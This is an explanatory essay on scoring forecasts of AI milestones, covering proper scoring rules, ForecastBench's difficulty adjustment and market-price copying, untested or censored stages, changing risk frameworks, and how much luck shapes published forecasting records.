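Correlation between outcomes can undo this improvement. If either all 100 models reach Critical or none does, the best report is again 0.5%. A long list of milestones therefore offers no protection if one development decides them all.

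This is a flaw in the score, and subtracting the baseline's score avoids it. Murphy also identified standardised versions of the Brier score that remain strictly proper. Dividing by other forecasters' scores can create the same kind of incentive. In an example by Witkowski and colleagues, a contest picks its winner by a lottery based on each person's share of the total score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance can raise their chance of winning from 71% to 74% by reporting 80%.

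Changing the units of a score can also make it improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the *Brier Index*, which is

(1 − √average Brier score) × 100.

A higher index is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50. The index was first described as strictly proper, but after a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute, which uses the index, agreed that this was an error.

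If the ten milestones are independent, the honest forecaster has an expected index of about 51 and the gambler about 38. If they all resolve together, the honest forecaster's expected index is 52 and the gambler's is 60, so someone who wanted the highest expected index should gamble, even without a rival. But once the outcomes are known, the index always ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, so the error doesn't affect a ranking.

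### Adjusting for difficult questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in each round come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the other half are about data series such as share prices.

Forecasters on ForecastBench don't all answer the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark therefore replaced the plain Brier score with a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score.

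*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the benchmark's code and explains how the benchmark estimates difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.03 on questions where the market scored 0.02, and another scores 0.20 on questions where the market scored 0.22. The first has the better plain score, but subtracting difficulty gives adjusted scores of +0.01 and −0.02, so the second ranks higher.

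On another leaderboard, where the AI systems don't see market prices, the benchmark estimates each question's difficulty with a statistical model. The model splits each score into a part due to the question and a part due to the forecaster, and estimates both together.

The institute tested the adjustment in a simulation with known levels of skill. Dominus reports the rank correlation between each score's ranking and the true one.

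| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

These figures concern only the order of the forecasters, and they depend on how the simulation generated its questions and forecasters.

Even after the adjustment, some questions reward forecasters more than others. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions where the market was least certain. The difference between the most and least certain groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but only 0.013 among the strongest entries. A forecaster who could choose uncertain questions might still gain a little, but ForecastBench requires AI systems to answer at least 95% of the questions and fills in missing forecasts with 50%.

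### Copying the market price

A forecaster who knows nothing about a question can often get a good score by copying a crowd or market forecast. This is a weakness of the question set, because its questions come with a forecast to copy. Paleka and colleagues warn that such copying can make comparisons between AI and human forecasters circular.

A peer score can reward copying. Metaculus notes that its Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, is better than most of the individual forecasts behind it, so repeating it tends to earn a positive peer score. The site's older *relative score* compared people with the median forecast, so a copier got about zero, but most people scored below zero and many found this discouraging. Metaculus now hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions so that early forecasters must use their own judgement.

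ForecastBench takes the opposite approach on its main leaderboard and gives everyone the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. To measure the effect, it runs its own AI models with and without that price. According to Dominus, their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the price.

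These results mattered in a dispute about whether AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute added that its results were stronger evidence for parity than for an AI lead, and that the human forecasts dated from 2024.

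Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. It cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The question was fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, using results up to 11 August 2026. To estimate how much each entry's average adjusted score could vary by chance, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples of its questions. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly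 better.

Two entries beat the market in uncorrected tests, Cassi by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus argues that these results deserve attention because others had singled out both entries before the analysis.

That argument is weaker for Cassi, because it had already reached the top of the same leaderboard when the institute named it. The superforecasters were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, so they were not chosen because of a lucky score. But their result rests on only 57 resolved questions, all forecast on one day in July 2024.

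The comparison was also stricter than it appears, because it used the market price on the due date, while the entries had been shown a price that was ten days older. Where both prices were known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would therefore be expected to score 0.0076 worse than the newer one, and with enough questions it could count among the 442. Using the older price, Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a copier would.

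The test may also understate the role of luck. It treated questions as independent, although one political or economic event can decide several of them. About half the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to beat the market. The test's failure to show that any forecaster beat the market is therefore weaker evidence than its finding that many did worse.

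The analysis also does not show which systems copied market prices. In one leading entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but a system could have reached similar forecasts independently. The outside teams had not published what information their systems received.

Dominus recommends that ForecastBench mark the copier's score on its leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks openly give every system the market price and measure only the improvement on it. A forecaster that copied the price would then score zero, showing that it had added nothing. The same approach could work for AI milestones, with an existing market price or survey median as the baseline.

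Published Brier Index values from different dates can't be compared directly, because the index also depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the set of questions had become harder. Their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.017 throughout, so it is the better figure to quote.

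## How should a stage be scored if it is never tested, redefined or still open?

A model that fails gate 1 never attempts gate 2, so nobody can check a forecast of how it would have done there. Scorers usually *void* such a forecast, or leave it out of the average. Whether this is safe depends on how they decide which forecasts to void.

### Gates the model never attempts

Suppose a forecaster believes forecast A, with conditional pass probabilities of 0.95, 0.63 and 0.17, and the scorer adds up the Brier scores of the gates the model attempts. The model has a 95% chance of attempting gate 2. If the forecaster reports *c* for that gate instead of 0.63, the expected score rises by

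0.95 × (*c* − 0.63)².

The forecaster controls only the second factor. The first is the chance that the model reaches gate 2, which doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score. The log score works the same way, as its gate-by-gate form suggests. A forecaster who is certain that the model will fail gate 1 can report any probability for gate 2 without changing their expected score, so in that case the score is proper but not strictly proper.

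The argument fails if the forecast influences whether the stage is tested. Suppose an evaluator runs gate 3 only when the forecast gives the model at least a 10% chance of passing it. If the model reaches gate 3, a forecaster who believes the chance is 17% expects a Brier score of 0.14 from reporting it honestly. Reporting 5% instead cancels the test and scores 0. Evaluators should therefore decide what to test without using the forecasts they are going to score.

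### Scoring only the milestones that happened

Voiding is much more harmful when it depends on the outcome being forecast. If a scorer counts only the milestones that happened, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named after this problem, shows more generally that if a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster's best report is their honest probabilities multiplied by the same weights and rescaled to add up to 1.

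For example, a forecaster might believe a model has a 90% chance of staying below High, an 8% chance of High and a 2% chance of Critical. If the scorer counts only models that reached High or Critical, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0%, 80% and 20%. That report has an expected log score of 0.50 on those models, compared with 2.80 for the honest report (lower is better).

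A forecaster could honestly give those percentages if asked which tier the model will get, given that it reaches at least High. A scorer who asks that question and voids it for models below High drops the same cases without distorting anything, because the forecasts apply only to the cases that remain.

A simulation in the same paper shows how misleading the selection can be. It compared a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every outcome with an "extremist" who deliberately shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

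| | True distribution | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 5.90 |
| Log score, highest 5% of outcomes | 2.30 | 1.88 |

The extremist wins on the highest outcomes under both scores. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but AI milestones rarely are.

People often make this selection in public debate. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and they were cleared only on appeal. Judging AI forecasters by who foresaw Astra's Critical rating also ignores the false alarms.

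*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that grouping forecasts by outcome can mislead even when the set is complete. In the earlier example of a calibrated forecaster who gave ten models 60% each, the forecasts look too low for the six that passed and too high for the four that failed. Grouping by forecast probability avoids this.

### When testing stops early

A result is incomplete if, for example, a model passes gate 1 and the evaluator then stops testing, so the model's stage could be 1, 2 or 3. The log score can use the total probability of those three stages, which is the reach probability of gate 1. The RPS can use gate 1 alone.

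| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 | −ln 0.65 = 0.431 |
| RPS, gate 1 only | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

Failing gate 1 settles all three gates at once, which can distort the RPS. Suppose the evaluator never planned to test beyond gate 1, and the scorer keeps every settled gate. Gates 2 and 3 then count only when the model fails gate 1, so a forecaster who believes A's probabilities can improve the expected score from 0.066 to 0.048 by reporting zero for both. The scorer should instead use gate 1 alone for every model, including those that failed it.

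Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a study before the event of interest. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for such data and described it as proper, but Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that it is not. If every patient's follow-up ends on the same day, a forecaster scores best by predicting that everyone will have had the event by then. In one of their examples, a false forecast scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better. They also proved that the log score for incomplete data is proper, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reached a similar result.

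The general remedy in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the observation, then score it. If the stopping point varies, the score must also account for how far testing would have gone if the model had kept passing. For example, if an evaluator randomly selects half the models for testing on all three gates and tests the rest on gate 1 only, gates 2 and 3 should count at half weight when a model fails gate 1. The log score needs no such weights. Jonkers and colleagues also warn against calculating the weights from the forecast being scored, because this can rank a wrong forecast above the true one.

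All these methods assume that, given what the forecaster already knows about the model, the decision to stop doesn't depend on the unseen result. An evaluator could violate this assumption by ending a run to save money when a model is doing badly at gate 2, and recording only that it passed gate 1. If this happens to half the models that would have failed gate 2, a true pass rate of 63% looks like 77% in the records, and forecasters score best by reporting 77%. However, if the question asks how far a model will get within a fixed budget, running out of budget is a final result and nothing is missing.

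### Drug trials that have not finished

*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI systems predict how far a drug will get as a treatment for a given disease, on a five-tier scale from 0 to 1. Many of the outcomes that had to be scored were unfinished.

| Outcome | Value | Share of 10,427 past programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Not past Phase I | 0 | 6.3% |
| Passed Phase I | 0.15 | 19.6% |
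| Passed Phase II | 0.45 | 20.9% |
| Passed Phase III | 0.65 | 15.7% |
| Approved | 1 | 37.4% |

A failed programme gets the value of the last phase it passed, and the penalty is the forecast's absolute error. For an ongoing programme, the current stage is a lower bound on the final one, so Wang and colleagues penalise a forecast only if it falls below the current stage.

This sensibly avoids treating an unfinished trial as a failure, but absolute error gives forecasters no reason to report a full distribution. The best report is the median, so on a yes/no question, someone who gives a drug a 51% chance of approval should report 1, just like someone who is 99% sure.

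The lower-bound rule can also pull forecasts towards the current stage. Suppose each drug has a 45% chance of failing in Phase II (value 0.15) and a 55% chance of eventual approval. If scoring waits until every outcome is final, the best report is 1. But if scoring happens when the failures are known and the surviving drugs have only passed Phase II, the best report is 0.45, because a higher report doesn't improve the score on the survivors and worsens it on the failures.

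The results also need a careful reading. A random guesser scores 0.869 out of 1 on this benchmark.

The same guesser would get only about 0.60 if every outcome were final and followed the historical pattern. Large penalties must be rare because of the lower bounds, a narrower spread of outcomes, or both. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect forecasting gets 100. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a set of biomedical tools raised its rescaled score from 54 to 62, or from 0.940 to 0.950 before rescaling.

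Asking for a probability for each of the five tiers would solve both problems, provided the stopping condition holds. A forecaster who repeated the historical shares would have assigned a 74% probability to passing at least Phase II, so a programme known only to have passed Phase II would add −ln 0.74 = 0.30 to the log score.

### Milestones that have not arrived

Forecasts of arrival dates have the same problem, because only milestones that have already arrived have dates to score. Suppose two people forecast ten milestones. The first gives each one a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 60% later. The second gives 45%, 45% and 10%. Two milestones arrive in each year and six are still open at the end of 2028, as the first forecaster expected.

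| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, four arrivals only | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Log score, all ten, with "later" as an outcome | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Brier score, arrival by end of 2027 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Brier score, arrival by end of 2028 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Scoring only the arrivals makes the second forecaster look much better. Fixed cut-off dates remove the bias, because on each date every milestone has either arrived or not. The scorer has to choose the dates in advance, because reviewing the forecasts whenever something dramatic happens makes the stopping point depend on the results.

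A score at a cut-off date doesn't test how forecasters spread their probability over later dates. If two people each put 60% on dates after 2028, but one spreads it over the 2030s and the other over the next century, they get the same score at the end of 2028.

### When the scale changes

Definitions can change while a question is open. AI Digest's survey included questions on whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise in four areas by the end of 2025. The persuasion question was whether any model would reach High. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, which voided that question. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so no later model could be rated Medium.

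The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy still counted because models had already reached Medium in both areas. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes. If a scale is dropped halfway through the year, voiding the unresolved questions creates the forecaster's dilemma again, because it keeps the early Yes answers and removes every question that could have resolved No.

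The resolvers also disagreed about the fourth question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In mid-2025, AI Digest said the question could no longer be resolved because the new framework tracked the area differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a Yes. A forecast of 30% would receive a Brier score of 0.49 under Epoch AI's decision and no score under AI Digest's.

Benchmarks and their reported scores can also change. OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, had a major update in July 2025 that changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of its tasks rely on live web pages, which can also change. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the year's best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of a 60% forecast from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The survey's question about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, specified the original seven tasks, but the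 final score covered only five.

A change of evaluator can distort the starting point. Forecasters who answered the FrontierMath question late in the survey saw a current best of about 25%, which came from OpenAI's testing of its o3 model. Epoch AI, which supplied the final figure of 40.7%, measured o3 at 18.7%. A "no change" baseline would therefore have missed by about 16 points using OpenAI's figure and 22 using Epoch AI's, so a forecaster's skill relative to that baseline depends on which figure the scorer uses.

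### What a developer's tier records

A developer's tier records a decision, as Astra's precautionary High rating in biology showed. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership has the final say. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI gave the same explanation for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

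The system card for ChatGPT agent also describes test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. A precautionary High classification may therefore turn out to be correct.

Question writers can ask about the developer's decision or a test result, depending on what the forecast is for. Someone preparing for new safeguards needs a forecast of the decision, while someone studying capabilities needs one of the test result. Writers can also ask both questions and compare the answers to see how much of a forecaster's error came from misjudging the company.

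### An audit of the evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. The sample is selective, so its percentages don't describe the whole field, but the records show how a new version of a test can change the scale.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Costa compared seven systems' results on two versions of this measure and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). If that is right, no single multiplier would convert old results to the new scale, and the same threshold in hours could be a different requirement on each version.

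Seven systems are too few to settle the matter. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31. He recommends planning for revisions by running the same systems, spread across the range of scores, on both versions.

The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's programme. Ten milestones based on one programme's tests may share the same errors, so they are weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten separate measurements would be.

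### Rules to fix in advance

Costa lists what a forecast should specify, including the test version, the model's tools and budget, and the scoring method. Together with the cases above, this suggests several rules that a question writer can set before anyone forecasts:

- Name the document or benchmark version that defines the stages, and keep a copy. OpenAI (2026) now has a second framework, for legal requirements, alongside the Preparedness Framework.
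- State whether the question is about a developer's decision or a test result.
- For a test result, name the evaluator, the budget and the number of attempts, and take the starting figure from the same evaluator. AI Digest refused to count a score of 71.7% on a coding benchmark because it came from the best of five attempts.
- Say which gates the evaluator will test and what would make testing stop.
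- Set the cut-off dates, and score every question on each date, whether or not the milestone has arrived.
- Decide what happens if the scale changes. If the organiser voids questions for this reason, the same rule should apply to questions on that scale that have already resolved.

For example, a question could ask whether OpenAI will treat a new model as Critical in AI self-improvement by the end of 2027, according to a published system card. If OpenAI renames its tiers, the resolver would use the lowest tier that requires safeguards during development, as Critical does now. If no such tier exists, the organiser would void every question on that scale.

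## What do scored forecasts of AI milestones show, and how much of it is luck?

Most scored records of AI forecasts cover a few dozen questions or fewer, and many of the outcomes depended on the same advances. These records can show that a crowd underestimated or overestimated progress in a given period, but they are much weaker evidence of which forecasters have skill.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey had 11 questions. Seven asked what a number would be at the end of 2025, and forecasters could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI reports how the 421 forecasters did.

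| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
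| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median was closer to the outcome than a "no change" forecast on every question except the last. Because the benchmarks were rising quickly, "no change" was easy to beat, and a forecast that extended the trend would have been harder to beat.

The median FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point, partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. With a different mix of early and late answers, the overall median would have missed by more.

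Some of the errors came from the information in the survey. In the progress report *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain that they gave 35% as the best Cybench score without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure was also out of date. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion, so someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion from that figure instead of $14 billion, though both are far below $30.4 billion.

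Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes. Everyone who answered the revenue question faced the same surprise, so adding more people would not have made the test much stronger. Only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been unusually careful.

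### Rescoring the risk tiers

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise above those of o1-preview. In the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Binksmith and colleagues swap the CBRN and cybersecurity ratings, but Epoch AI's table matches OpenAI's. The survey questions also fit OpenAI's version, since each asked about a rise of one tier. If the swapped ratings were right, the answer to the cybersecurity question would have been Yes from the start.

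Persuasion dropped out when OpenAI changed its framework. Epoch AI counted the other three as Yes. The median forecasts can be scored as follows.

| Question | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at Medium or above | 60% | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| CBRN at High or above | 30% | 0.490 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy at Medium or above | 65% | 0.123 | 0.431 |
| Average | | 0.258 | 0.715 |
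| Always forecasting 50% | | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The crowd did slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time. With three questions, this means very little. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly the right probabilities and the outcomes were independent, a forecaster who reported them would, about 40% of the time, do worse on either score than someone who always said 50%.

The result also depends on the CBRN question, which the resolvers disagreed about. Without that question, the crowd's average Brier score is 0.141 and its log score is 0.471, both much better than the scores from forecasting 50% every time.

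The outcomes were also not independent, because two of the three Yes answers came from the same generation of models within about five weeks of the survey's close. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published shortly after the survey closed, rated that model Medium for autonomy but Low for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating rose to Medium with deep research, a web research tool. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, says that an early version of o3 powered the tool. The biology rating took longer to reach High. In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* still placed both models below High in every area.

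Because each answer is a single reach probability, the survey also can't give a ranked probability score (RPS) for the whole scale.

### A leaderboard without a published formula

The survey had a public leaderboard of 413 people. The research group AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, says in its post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Eli Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Neither the post nor Epoch AI's analysis states the method. The analysis gives only the range of scores, from about −6 to 2, with higher scores better.

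A formula that compares forecasters with one another and heavily penalizes large misses could produce scores centred near zero with a long tail of bad results, but so could other formulas. Without the formula, outsiders can't check whether the score was strictly proper or how it treated skipped questions.

Timing had a large effect on the ranking. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. The other 275 had seen the announcement when they answered, so a ranking that combines both groups partly measures when people filled in the survey.

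Forecasters could also rank high despite large errors. Ajeya Cotra, who came third and answered before the announcement, reviewed her forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. They were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little more than half the actual figure.

Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on average on the benchmark questions (0.059 against −0.014), but a difference that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good.

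Chance matters even more at the top of a long ranking. If all 413 people had the same skill and their scores varied only by luck, the winner's score would typically be about three standard deviations above the average.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about longer periods. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened and the resulting log scores.

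| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
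| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The gap of 1.04 means the experts typically gave the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The scores are for each group's combined forecast, and the average of the members' individual scores could be quite different.

A log score of 2.60 also can't be compared with the 0.715 from the risk-tier questions, because those questions had only two possible answers instead of a range of values or dates.

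The Olympiad result may also flatter the experts, because counting early arrivals but not the milestones still open favours whoever expected faster progress.

Nobody can calculate an RPS from these figures, because they give only the probability each group assigned to the true outcome, not how it divided the rest among the other ranges. Suppose the MATH question had four ranges and the result fell in the highest. If the superforecasters had put their other 90.7% on the next range down, their RPS would be 0.82. If they had put it all on the lowest range, it would be 2.47. The experts' RPS could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.85, so the summary doesn't show which group scored better. To calculate the scores, readers would need the organiser to publish the probability of every range.

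Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. As with AI, experts had been more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but this time they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' advantage on AI might therefore come partly from expecting faster technological change in general, though the institute's comparison may involve different experts in each field.

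Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. But a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the four AI outcomes in the table.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

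The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. It found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. These results give no reason to favour either the worried or the unworried, but accuracy and risk estimates could still be related, because luck in the accuracy scores weakens any measured correlation. If luck caused three quarters of the variance in those scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2.

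### Two older records

A 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible for AI. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 had happened by February 2023 and gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, would have scored 0.215 by giving each task a 31% chance. The researchers' advantage over that forecaster is small given that there were only 32 questions. Several of Levermore's judgements were also close calls, and his 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15.

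Levermore also tested whether the researchers had the pace right. Moving every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, which kept the overall pace but lost the order, and the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first.

The survey's wording also affected the answers. Researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of 10 years, but those who were asked for the chance within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. A scorer who converts dates into probabilities could therefore get a different result from one who asks for probabilities directly.

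Metaculus scored its own Community Prediction on 64 yes/no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207. It then simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right. Luck alone made the score worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so the record is compatible with perfect calibration.

On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the Community Prediction had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. When Metaculus resampled the questions, the community did as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time. But beating an even spread is not very impressive, because most people can rule out some of the range.

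### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, and reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Even so, they greatly underestimated progress on some benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

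Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results up to the autumn of 2026. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but the actual figure was 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts were closer but also underestimated it.

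The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, a forecast that would receive a log score of 2.66.

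These comparisons are biased towards showing that people were too cautious, because most of the questions concern records or totals that tend only to rise. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong long before the deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. For example, if Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is too high, we won't know until then. The bias can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it can exaggerate the share of forecasts that were too low.

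In both the Persuasion Tournament and LEAP, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. Rapid progress in the same few years drove both results, so they are not independent tests. If progress had slowed in 2023, the superforecasters might well have looked like the better judges of AI.

### How many questions it takes

To see how much evidence a comparison of skill needs, suppose that every milestone has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When a milestone happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, it is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). On average, the first forecaster gains

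0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The difference varies a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times the average gain. Suppose a scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with only a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of independent questions needed is about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

The log score needs about 690 questions. Picking whoever has the better average takes fewer, and would be right 95% of the time after about 230.

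More generally, if the true probability is *q* and the less accurate forecaster is off by *g*, the Brier score needs about

31.4 × *q*(1 − *q*) / *g*²

questions. Doubling the error cuts the number to a quarter, so telling 70% from 50% takes about 165. Small differences between rare events are much harder. If models reach Critical 2% of the time, telling a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 1% would take about 6,200 questions, and OpenAI's tiers don't produce outcomes on anything like that scale.

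These figures are for a *paired comparison*, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the scorer analyses the difference between their scores on each one. Pairing removes much of the luck, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. If the two forecasters had answered separate questions of the same kind, each would have needed about 3,300 questions. Pairing can help even more when questions vary in difficulty, because difficulty cancels out within each pair.

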